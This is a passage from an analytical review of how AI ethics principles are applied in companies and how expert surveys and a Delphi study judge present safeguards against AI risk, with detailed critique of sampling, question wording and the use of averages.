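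This tactic works for some problems and not others. If a voice assistant fails to understand customers with a certain accent, the company has a commercial reason to fix the defect. The tactic is less suited to deciding whether the company should sell software for monitoring employees' moods, because the software may work perfectly and break no law. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The Stanford interviewees likewise found it hard or even impossible to suggest that their company should not use a new AI feature at all.

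Even successful ethics work may not last, because technology companies frequently reorganise their teams. Ali and colleagues found that these reorganisations cut ethics staff off from the colleagues they had persuaded and from knowledge of earlier work. A new product manager, for example, may not know that their predecessor informally agreed to a fairness check before every release. The specialist then has to start again, at some personal risk. Morley and colleagues' interviewees feared retaliation, and several mentioned the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

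Privacy often fares better, and the Australian interviews suggest why. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about the government's eight AI ethics principles. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency in 18 and privacy in 17, but fairness in only 10 and human-centred values in 3. (The interviewers asked each person to begin with the three or four most relevant principles, so a low count does not prove neglect.)

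At CSIRO, people outside the project could enforce privacy. Hospitals, companies or other partners could refuse to hand over their data, and a research ethics committee had to approve some uses of it. One participant said that access to data sometimes decided whether a project went ahead. Privacy had drawbacks here too, since removing personal details could make a model less accurate, but the researchers could not ignore it. CSIRO is a public research body, so its staff may face less pressure to release products than staff at a company. Still, the contrast suggests that teams are more likely to follow a principle when someone who does not share their deadline can say no.

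### When everyone shares the purpose

Commercial pressure explains much of this pattern, but probably not all of it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who were developing or governing AI to combat human trafficking (*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, 2026). The participants worked for charities, research bodies, law enforcement and companies. Nearly everyone in this field wants to protect victims, so if good intentions were enough, the participants should have agreed on what the principles required.

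The participants disagreed even about privacy. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation. Because an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses and has a button for leaving quickly. Another participant, who investigates traffickers using data from the dark web and elsewhere, said that where people are being exploited, "they have no right to privacy". Both were trying to protect victims, but they differed over whether traceable data would endanger victims or help to find them.

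Some participants turned a principle into a lasting feature of their product. The developers of a screening tool for workers considered adding photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers rejected it because the photographs could put workers at risk. Others lacked the means to act on their conclusions. One participant thought that a tool for detecting forced labour should be designed with the people it would affect, but had neither the money nor the contacts to do this, and the prototype remained unfinished. Another developer passed the responsibility on, arguing that the ethics of a technology are a matter for whoever applies it, because its creator can't know how people will use it.

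The study covers an unusual field, relies on what participants said without observing their work, and included no survivors. But it suggests that profit and speed don't fully explain why companies ignore ethics, as Hagendorff argues they do. People without a profit motive still have to agree on what a principle requires, pay for the work and accept that it is their job.

### What staff think makes adoption work

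Kelley (2022), in *Employee Perceptions of the Effective Adoption of AI Principles*, asked 49 people who worked with AI in financial services what helps a company put its principles into effect. Kelley identified eleven conditions:

- support from managers
- communication
- training
- an ethics officer or committee
- a way to report concerns
- enforcement, such as audits and penalties
- measurement of whether staff follow the principles
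- detailed technical guidance
- adequate technical systems, including a full list of the company's AI projects
- a suitable structure, such as a central AI team
- cooperation between disciplines

The list of projects matters because a company cannot apply its principles to a model it has lost track of. Only a couple of organisations checked whether staff followed the principles.

Other studies support parts of Kelley's list and add to it. Almost all of them mention leadership backing, yet only 13 per cent of Morley and colleagues' respondents thought that executives should be responsible for ethical design. Another 24 per cent chose everyone involved, which may include executives. Deng and colleagues emphasise staff, time and money, which start-ups find especially hard to spare. Ali and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues both found that ethics staff suffered from a lack of authority to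 stop a release, which is not a separate item on Kelley's list.

None of these studies compared the outcomes of products made with leadership backing, or with a reviewer who could stop a release, with those of similar products made without them. Kelley acknowledges that participants may have given answers that made them look good, and recommends measuring behaviour directly. The closest evidence is Kaptein's correlation between managers' treatment of a business code and misconduct at work, which does not concern AI. A large company could run a much better test by giving ethics reviewers the power to delay releases in a randomly chosen half of its product teams, then counting the known problems that remained at launch and the complaints that followed in each half.

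Staff also say that law is effective, because it gives them an argument that managers already accept. Morley and colleagues concluded that law was practitioners' main motive for acting on principles and seemed to be the only accepted reason for spending extra money on them. Deng and colleagues found that even the expectation of a law can lead companies to hire staff and write internal policies. However, they warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up the right offices and paperwork without changing its products. They cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on how firms responded to American anti-discrimination law by creating personnel procedures, which courts treated as evidence of good conduct even where little else had changed. An AI company could similarly appoint an ethics officer, train its staff and open a hotline for concerns, which would meet three of Kelley's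 eleven conditions, without giving anyone the power to hold back a release.

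## Opinion surveys of experts on whether ethics frameworks will work

Developers can describe how their own company treats its principles, but few can judge whether principles will make AI safer in general. Several organisations have asked experts broader questions like this, usually in surveys where each expert answers once and, unlike in a Delphi study, cannot revise the answer. News reports tend to summarise the results as "what experts think", although the figures depend heavily on how the researchers designed the survey.

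### How a one-round survey works

Survey results depend on who counts as an expert, because experts in different jobs disagree. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of people in the United States who work on AI. Of those at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. A sample with four academics for every company employee would produce an overall figure of about 56 per cent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 39), and the opposite mix about 43 per cent, so the mix alone can determine whether a majority lacks confidence. Forecasts also differ by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found academics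 more sceptical than staff at frontier developers that AI progress would become explosive.

Researchers who recruit experts from a list of conference authors leave out many engineers and regulators who don't publish. Picking experts by reputation can bring them in, but researchers may then pick people whose views they already know.

Low response rates can distort expert surveys just as they distort surveys of practitioners. Suppose that 10,000 experts are evenly divided over whether ethical principles will work. If 8 per cent of the pessimists reply and only 4 per cent of the optimists, the researchers receive 400 pessimistic answers and 200 optimistic ones, and report that 67 per cent of experts are pessimistic. In general,

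reported share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

where *p* is the true share of pessimists, *a* is their response rate and *b* is the optimists' response rate. Inviting ten times as many people would produce ten times as many answers and the same 67 per cent. The usual margin of error, about 4 percentage points for 600 replies, does not include this bias. It allows only for the luck of the draw in a random sample.

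Self-selection can be much stronger than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the Harvard question also used slightly different wording and a different answer format, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

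The wording of a question also affects the result. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 that worded the question differently. The share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 per cent, though some of the spread may come from differences in timing and polling method.

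### The Pew and Elon University canvass

The best-known survey about the future of AI principles is an opt-in canvass that Pew ran with Elon University in the summer of 2020. It asked whether, by 2030, most of the AI systems that organisations use would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) reports that 68 per cent answered no and 32 per cent yes.

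The organisers emailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, and 602 people responded. Some invitees had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, and others were officials, academics, business leaders and campaigners. Invitees could share the link, so nobody can calculate a true response rate. Among the respondents who described themselves, 77 per cent were based in North America and 37 per cent were professors or teachers, while only 9 per cent were technology developers or administrators.

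Pew Research Center warns that the results describe only the people who replied. If pessimists had been twice as likely as optimists to respond, an evenly divided group of invitees would have produced almost the same result. Nobody checked whether response rates differed in this way, and there is no evidence that they did.

Respondents also answered a question that few of them can have known much about, since very few people are experts in both quantum computing and AI ethics. The canvass asked how likely quantum computing was to help create ethical AI systems over the next decade, and offered four answers from "very likely" to "very unlikely", with no "I don't know" option. Of the 551 people who answered, 49 per cent chose one of the two "likely" options.

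Respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT and before the EU passed its AI Act, so the industry they were judging and the laws governing it have since changed.

### What a "no" could mean

The report's title says experts doubt ethical design will be "adopted", but the survey question was whether AI systems would "employ" ethical principles. A person could have answered no for at least three reasons, and respondents' written comments include examples of each.

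- Organisations will not adopt the principles. Mike Godwin, a lawyer formerly at the Wikimedia Foundation, expected falling costs to bring AI into use before ethical safeguards were ready. The futurist Jamais Cascio expected developers to build ethics into some systems that deal directly with people, but not into programs for high-frequency trading.
- Organisations will adopt the principles but not follow them. Many respondents thought that companies would continue to pursue profit and that governments would continue to pursue surveillance and control, whatever either had published.
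- Organisations will follow the principles, but the principles will not be enough. The consultant Barry Chudakov thought existing ethical frameworks had some value but that there were "pages and chapters missing". He was thinking mainly of religious traditions, but the same could be true of a modern AI framework that omits dangerous capabilities.

These reasons call for different remedies. A legal requirement could get organisations to adopt principles. If organisations adopt principles and then ignore them, someone has to inspect their work and penalise breaches. If the principles are inadequate, someone has to rewrite them before compliance will help.

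A respondent might also have answered no without strongly believing any of the three. Someone who gave adoption a 70 per cent chance, and compliance after adoption the same chance, would put the chance of both at 49 per cent and would have to answer no. Someone who expected ethical principles to shape 40 per cent of all AI systems would also have to answer no, even though that would be a considerable achievement.

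The word "primarily" also makes the standard hard to meet. A diagnostic program could meet strict safety and privacy standards even if the company sold it mainly to make money. The word "employ" is vague. The economist Marcel Fafchamps pointed out that a driverless car must sometimes protect either its occupants or other people on the road, so its design contains an ethical principle even if nobody wrote one down. To find out in 2030 which camp was right, somebody would have to count the world's AI systems and judge the purpose of each.

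### The reasons each camp gave

The pessimists thought it hard to define ethical AI across different cultures and situations, and noted that people who build AI get little formal training in ethics. They also thought that the companies and governments that control AI mostly have goals other than ethics, and that competition between the United States and China would matter more than any ethical concern. Some added that many systems are too opaque for outsiders to notice or remedy abuses.

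Optimists saw a consensus emerging from several years of work on ethical AI, much of it based on biomedical ethics. They expected some fields to develop good rules early and others to copy them. They also expected markets and courts to drive out the worst systems, and thought AI could help find and fix unethical ones.

The argument from consensus is fairly weak, since the frameworks agree much more on the names of principles than on what those principles require. Markets and courts are a better reason for hope. Customers may well abandon a chatbot that gives them bad advice. But rejected job applicants aren't customers of the company that made the screening software, and they may never learn that it treated them unfairly. Courts can help such people, but then the law deserves much of the credit. So respondents who answered "yes" in the canvass don't necessarily have confidence in voluntary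 principles.

The pessimists' argument about motives is likewise stronger against voluntary principles than against binding rules.

Some respondents instead asked whether AI systems would be less biased than the people and institutions they replace. By that standard, a flawed system could still reduce harm, and a respondent could answer no to the question about principles while being hopeful about the effects of AI.

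### Agreement on what companies should do

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed a smaller and more specialised group in 2023. It invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.

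In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found that an average of 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should follow each practice, while 4.6 per cent disagreed. For seven practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders, 98 per cent agreed.

The 55 per cent response rate is very good for a survey of experts. But GovAI chose the invitees for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and most people in that field already believe it is important. Of the 33 respondents who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind.

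Every statement in the survey was about what companies "should" do. Agreement therefore does not show whether companies already do these things, or how much risk would remain if they all did. An expert could agree with all 50 statements whether they thought companies already did all of these things or none of them.

It was also easy to agree, because respondents rated each practice separately and never had to choose between practices or say what a company should give up to adopt one. Some statements left the hardest decision open. One said that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which two people could support while disagreeing completely about when to pause. All 50 statements were also worded so that agreeing meant supporting a practice. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and researchers can reduce this effect by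 reversing the wording of half the statements.

The three practices with the least support were telling other companies before releasing a powerful model, not releasing a model much more capable than any existing one, and letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before release. Each could reduce a company's lead over its rivals. Even these practices had more support than opposition, but the pattern suggests that experts hesitate most over precautions that could put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

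Staff at AI companies agreed more strongly than academics, with an average score of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. This could mean that they knew the practices were feasible, or that their employers already followed many of them. Their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do when a safety test could delay a release.

The survey's respondents supported dozens of specific measures and proposed 50 more, which weakly suggests they thought general principles were not enough. But GovAI did not ask them whether the measures would be enough, or how much the measures would reduce harm if every company adopted them.

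### Trust in companies and in regulation

Pew came closer to asking how people expect companies to behave in its 2024 survey, which found very different views among academics and company employees. It surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States, and 5,410 American adults from a panel recruited through random sampling of home addresses.

| View | US adults | AI experts |
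|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population of American adults. It could not do this for the experts, because nobody has a reliable count of AI experts or their characteristics. The right-hand column therefore shows the views of the 1,013 experts surveyed, which may not represent those of AI experts in general.

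The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect good effects from AI, yet almost as likely to distrust the companies that make it, so a general dislike of the technology cannot explain their distrust. One expert who worked in industry told Pew that companies have a great deal of responsibility but don't give it enough weight when deciding what to pursue and how quickly to release it.

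Most experts worried that the government would do too little, but most also doubted that it could regulate effectively, so these answers do not show support for every kind of regulation. Pew also did not ask whether a company's published principles affected respondents' confidence. A person might distrust companies because they have no principles, because they ignore the ones they have, or because no principle could make the technology safe.

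### How familiarity, framing and selection shape the results

Experts who know the research on a risk may judge it differently from those who don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about catastrophic risks and asked how well they knew some terms from AI safety research. One was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

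Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern could lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. The correlations were also small. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

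Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random, and asked for their views again afterwards, but opinions hardly changed. This result does not support the idea that sceptics simply lack information, although a five-minute text cannot convey as much as years of reading. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the same fellowship programme that funded the study.

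The same doubt applies to surveys about ethics frameworks. The Pew and Elon canvass did not ask respondents which frameworks they had read. A technology executive who had seen only a few corporate slogans and a lawyer who had helped write detailed guidelines might both have answered no while thinking of very different documents.

Critics have examined framing most closely in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. That survey produced the median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction or permanent loss of power. The average answer to the same question was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures, so reporting the average instead of the median more than triples the result.

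In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared catastrophe. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned about such a risk, and that at least one survey should include the question.

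Grace's reply is reasonable, since nobody can learn how seriously researchers take a danger without asking about it. But the wording of a survey can change who answers it. Dietterich was one of about 20,000 people invited, and declined after reading the questions. If many sceptics did the same, the 2,778 people who took part were more worried than the field as a whole. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had also left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who attend those conferences might have given more weight to present harms, such as discrimination.

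*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as though they had special access to the future, and conceals how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Its survey instead asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent).

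This approach reveals concerns that a question about extinction would miss, but its own framing can also affect the answers. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already occurring. The low figure for existential risk also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers, because they counted it separately from alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), general safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Together these categories contain up to 12 per cent of the answers, which would put them above malicious use. Grouping all kinds of misuse would create an even larger category, with nearly 25 per cent. Both groupings are defensible, so the ranking is less reliable than the individual figures.

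O'Donovan and colleagues sent almost 100,000 survey invitations and received 4,260 usable responses. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to represent all AI researchers.

### Questions that would measure adequacy

Surveys published in 2026 come closer to measuring whether experts think present arrangements are good enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that only 5 per cent of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI. More than 70 per cent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change, much as Godwin had predicted in 2020. But these are forecasts about institutions, and a framework might reduce some harms even while regulators fall behind.

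*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports on another survey, of 111 American national security practitioners. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global leadership in AI. Cybersecurity Dive highlights the finding that the US government cannot verify what frontier developers claim. That would make it hard for anyone outside a company to know whether it follows its own principles. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

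None of these surveys asked how much difference ethics frameworks make. A better survey would separate adoption, compliance and sufficiency, and apply each to a particular principle and risk. For the principle that people must be able to stop an AI agent before it causes serious harm, the questions might be:

1. If no law requires it, what share of companies that sell AI agents will have a published policy by the end of 2029 stating who can stop an agent and which signs of trouble oblige them to do so?
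2. Among companies with such a policy, in what share of the cases it covers will staff follow it, including cases where stopping the agent loses the company money?
3. If every company had such a policy and always followed it, how many fewer serious incidents would agents cause than if no company had one, and would the remaining risk be acceptable?

Each question should ask for a percentage and a reason, and allow "don't know". Respondents should also state whether they have read any policies of this kind. The researchers could then press a random sample of nonrespondents for answers, to find out whether their views differed.

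The table uses two invented experts to illustrate what the answers would add. The last column is the product of the other three, on the rough assumption that all companies pose similar risks and that incidents fall in proportion to compliance.

| | Companies adopting | Cases in which they comply | Fewer incidents if all comply | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 50% | 40% | 16% |
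| Expert B | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Both experts would probably say that voluntary principles will not be enough, but they would recommend different measures. If a law made every company adopt such a policy and compliance stayed the same, the expected reduction would rise to 40 per cent on Expert B's figures but only to 20 per cent on Expert A's. On Expert A's figures, it would be better to spend the money on inspectors, because full compliance by the companies that had already adopted the policy would raise the reduction to 32 per cent.

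## Delphi studies and official expert panels on present safeguards

Unlike a one-round survey, a Delphi study lets experts learn why others answered differently and correct an answer if they misread the question. Official advisory panels go further and ask their members to agree on a single text. Both methods produced prominent warnings about AI in 2026. Neither warning was specifically about ethics frameworks, so working out what they imply about those frameworks takes some care.

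### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s. A typical study has five steps:

1. The organisers recruit a panel and send every expert the same questions.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the range of answers, along with the reasons.
4. Each expert answers again, and may revise the first answer or keep it.
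5. The organisers repeat the exchange for a set number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing much.

The rounds are meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding. For example, one expert might put the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack at 2 per cent because they considered only biological weapons, while another might put it at 40 per cent because they included attacks on power grids. Once they read each other's reasons, they can answer the same question, and any remaining gap is a real difference of opinion. Anonymity is meant to reduce conformity and deference, since the experts don't know who gave each answer.

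The Delphi method can't correct for a panel that was unusual from the start. Agreement in the last round also doesn't prove that the experts have learned anything, since some people move towards the middle only because they are outnumbered.

### The panel of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT-led study of the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository, Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team recruited them from its own database of authors and conference attendees, other participants' recommendations, professional networks, and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people it invited from the database or on a recommendation, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. About 40 per cent of the panel came through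 professional networks or the public form, for which no response rate can be calculated.

The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts received charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. In all, 214 people (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. If the people who disagreed most with the group were the most likely to leave, the final answers would show more agreement than the original panel had. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easier to keep an answer than to reconsider it.

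Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. This kept out uninformed guesses, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a risk may be especially worried about it, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. The panel was 68 per cent male and 79 per cent from Europe or North America.

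Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The two lowest levels were negligible and minor, and the other three had the following thresholds for physical and financial harm.

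| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The full scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, the environment and democratic norms. A global collapse of democracy, for example, counted as catastrophic. Meeting the threshold in one area was enough, so a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe does not mean a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths. The financial threshold is much lower than the one for deaths. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, a million deaths would be equivalent to over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

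The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a trial with six experts, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left the scale with no level for a loss of $50 billion.

The team also calculated a mean severity by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. An expert who gave the five levels 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 per cent would have a mean of

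(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.35) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.5

Someone who divided the points equally between "substantial" and "severe" would also get 3.5, despite ruling out a catastrophe. A ranking by mean severity is therefore different from a ranking by the chance of catastrophe.

### Results under the two scenarios

The experts gave answers for two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific safeguards. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

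Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. The bracketed intervals show roughly how much each average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
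|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale. But experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). In their comments, experts often blamed conditions that no safeguard on a single model could change. One wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so their power reinforces itself.

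Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up their figures would not give it. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18). But the risks overlap. For example, a race between companies could lead to the release of a model with a dangerous capability, which someone then uses to build a biological weapon, so a single catastrophe could fall under three risks. With enough overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the largest figure for any single risk.

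The experts agreed less about priorities than the ranking suggests. When asked to choose the three risks that most concerned them, only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. Perhaps the experts worried about harms that the severity scale measured poorly, such as a gradual loss of independence.

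### Whether the study shows that present frameworks are inadequate

The business-as-usual scenario covered laws, company safety policies, technical safeguards and the ways people actually used AI, as well as ethics frameworks. Critics of the frameworks could point out that hundreds existed in 2025 and experts still expected a high chance of catastrophe if nothing changed, but that forecast reflects all of these factors together. The scenario's legal content was also unclear. The EU had passed its AI Act, but parts of it did not yet apply, so one expert might have counted those parts as existing practice and another as new safeguards.

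The study also lacked a scenario without ethics frameworks, so its results cannot show how much principles contribute. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent under present arrangements. They could have given the same figure whether those arrangements had achieved nothing or had already cut the chance from, say, 40 per cent. A cut of that size would have prevented a great deal of expected harm and still left a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

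On average, the panel expected large risks to remain even with every existing principle, law and company policy in place. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many approaches to managing risk. If the panel is roughly right, present arrangements are inadequate as a whole, regardless of how well the principles within them work.

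The improvement under pragmatic mitigations is harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues described that scenario in one sentence because they feared a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured better testing within companies, and another a licensing law with heavy fines. Nobody can therefore attribute the fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent to either voluntary measures or binding rules.

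The scenario also assumes that organisations and governments make the effort. This may help explain why the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the one for dangerous capabilities fell by 44 per cent. Assuming that every company takes sensible precautions already rules out much of the race between companies. The study gives other possible explanations for the largest falls. Experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce or believed that work on them had already begun, or the estimates may have fallen further because they started higher.

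### Beliefs, frequencies and averages

The percentages describe what the panel believed. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 20 per cent chances of rain by counting whether it rained on about a fifth of those days, but a forecast for a single five-year period can't be checked this way, and most of the catastrophes in question have no precedent. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures are not calibrated frequencies. They chose specialists who could tell 24 technical risks apart, and acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do.

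They add that the panel's estimates were broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is only mildly reassuring, because an estimate of 2.1 per cent would then be consistent with one of 21 per cent, and only the higher figure exceeds the 10 per cent that the study's argument for mandatory safeguards relies on. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths.

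An average can also misrepresent the typical expert. Imagine a panel of ten in which eight members put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and two put it at 85 per cent. The mean is

(8 × 5 + 2 × 85) / 10 = 21 per cent

The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent. Eight of the ten panel members put the chance at about 5 per cent and none put it at 21 per cent, so a headline reading "experts see a 21 per cent chance" would be misleading, even though 21 per cent is the correct mean.

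The mean still has some use in such a case. A minister who thought each of the ten equally likely to be right should plan for a 21 per cent chance. But the minister should also know that the figure depends on two people. If one of them had declined the invitation, the mean would have been about 14 per cent.

The Delphi panel was larger, so one person's estimate usually affected the mean less. Still, for a risk that only 34 people rated, one expert moving from 5 to 85 per cent would raise the mean by more than 2 percentage points. The published figures for the chance of catastrophe are means, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. This disagreement does not prove that the panel's estimates had the lopsided pattern of the invented example, but the team has published its data, so other researchers can check.

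The intervals in the table do not solve this problem, and they do not allow for self-selection either.

### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They judged AI users and affected members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. For responsibility, they gave companies that develop general-purpose models medians of 4 or 5, governments, regulators and standards bodies similar scores, and members of the public 2 or 3. They rated the information industry, finance and national security as the most vulnerable parts of the economy.

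Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60 per cent of the experts chose the median and at least 90 per cent were within one point of it. Consensus was common where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and rare where it was "moderately vulnerable". The researchers usefully distinguish ratings of vulnerability, where better evidence could settle many disputes, from ratings of responsibility, where disputes are partly moral. For example, experts can know exactly how a cloud company's computers contributed to a harm and still disagree about whether the company should pay.

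The responsibility scores are also ambiguous because the definition combined three things: whether a group should act, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and whether it helps cause the harm. A developer could get 5 because it has the best engineers or because it created the danger. A high score therefore does not imply confidence in developers' voluntary commitments.

The survey did not ask which mitigations would work, so its results are not evidence for or against present safeguards. MIT's page about the study lists, among the implications to which "experts point", that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. But that argument comes from Saeri and colleagues, who combine the ratings with economic reasoning. They argue that the people most exposed to harm have little power to prevent it, while the developers who could prevent it face the same temptation to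 rush as the two companies in the earlier example. Standards, inspections and liability narrow this gap in aviation and medicine. The argument is good, and some experts made similar points in their comments, but the support for it comes mainly from economics and the history of other industries.

The study also identifies a weakness in relying on governments instead, because the experts rated both competitive dynamics and governance failure as serious risks. A company under pressure from rivals has a reason to lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups the experts held most responsible could fail together.

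### How an official panel reaches a joint text

Governments also get expert judgement from standing panels, whose members discuss a question and publish advice in the panel's name. The European Commission has two that deal with AI. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors covers science in general, and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies covers ethics.

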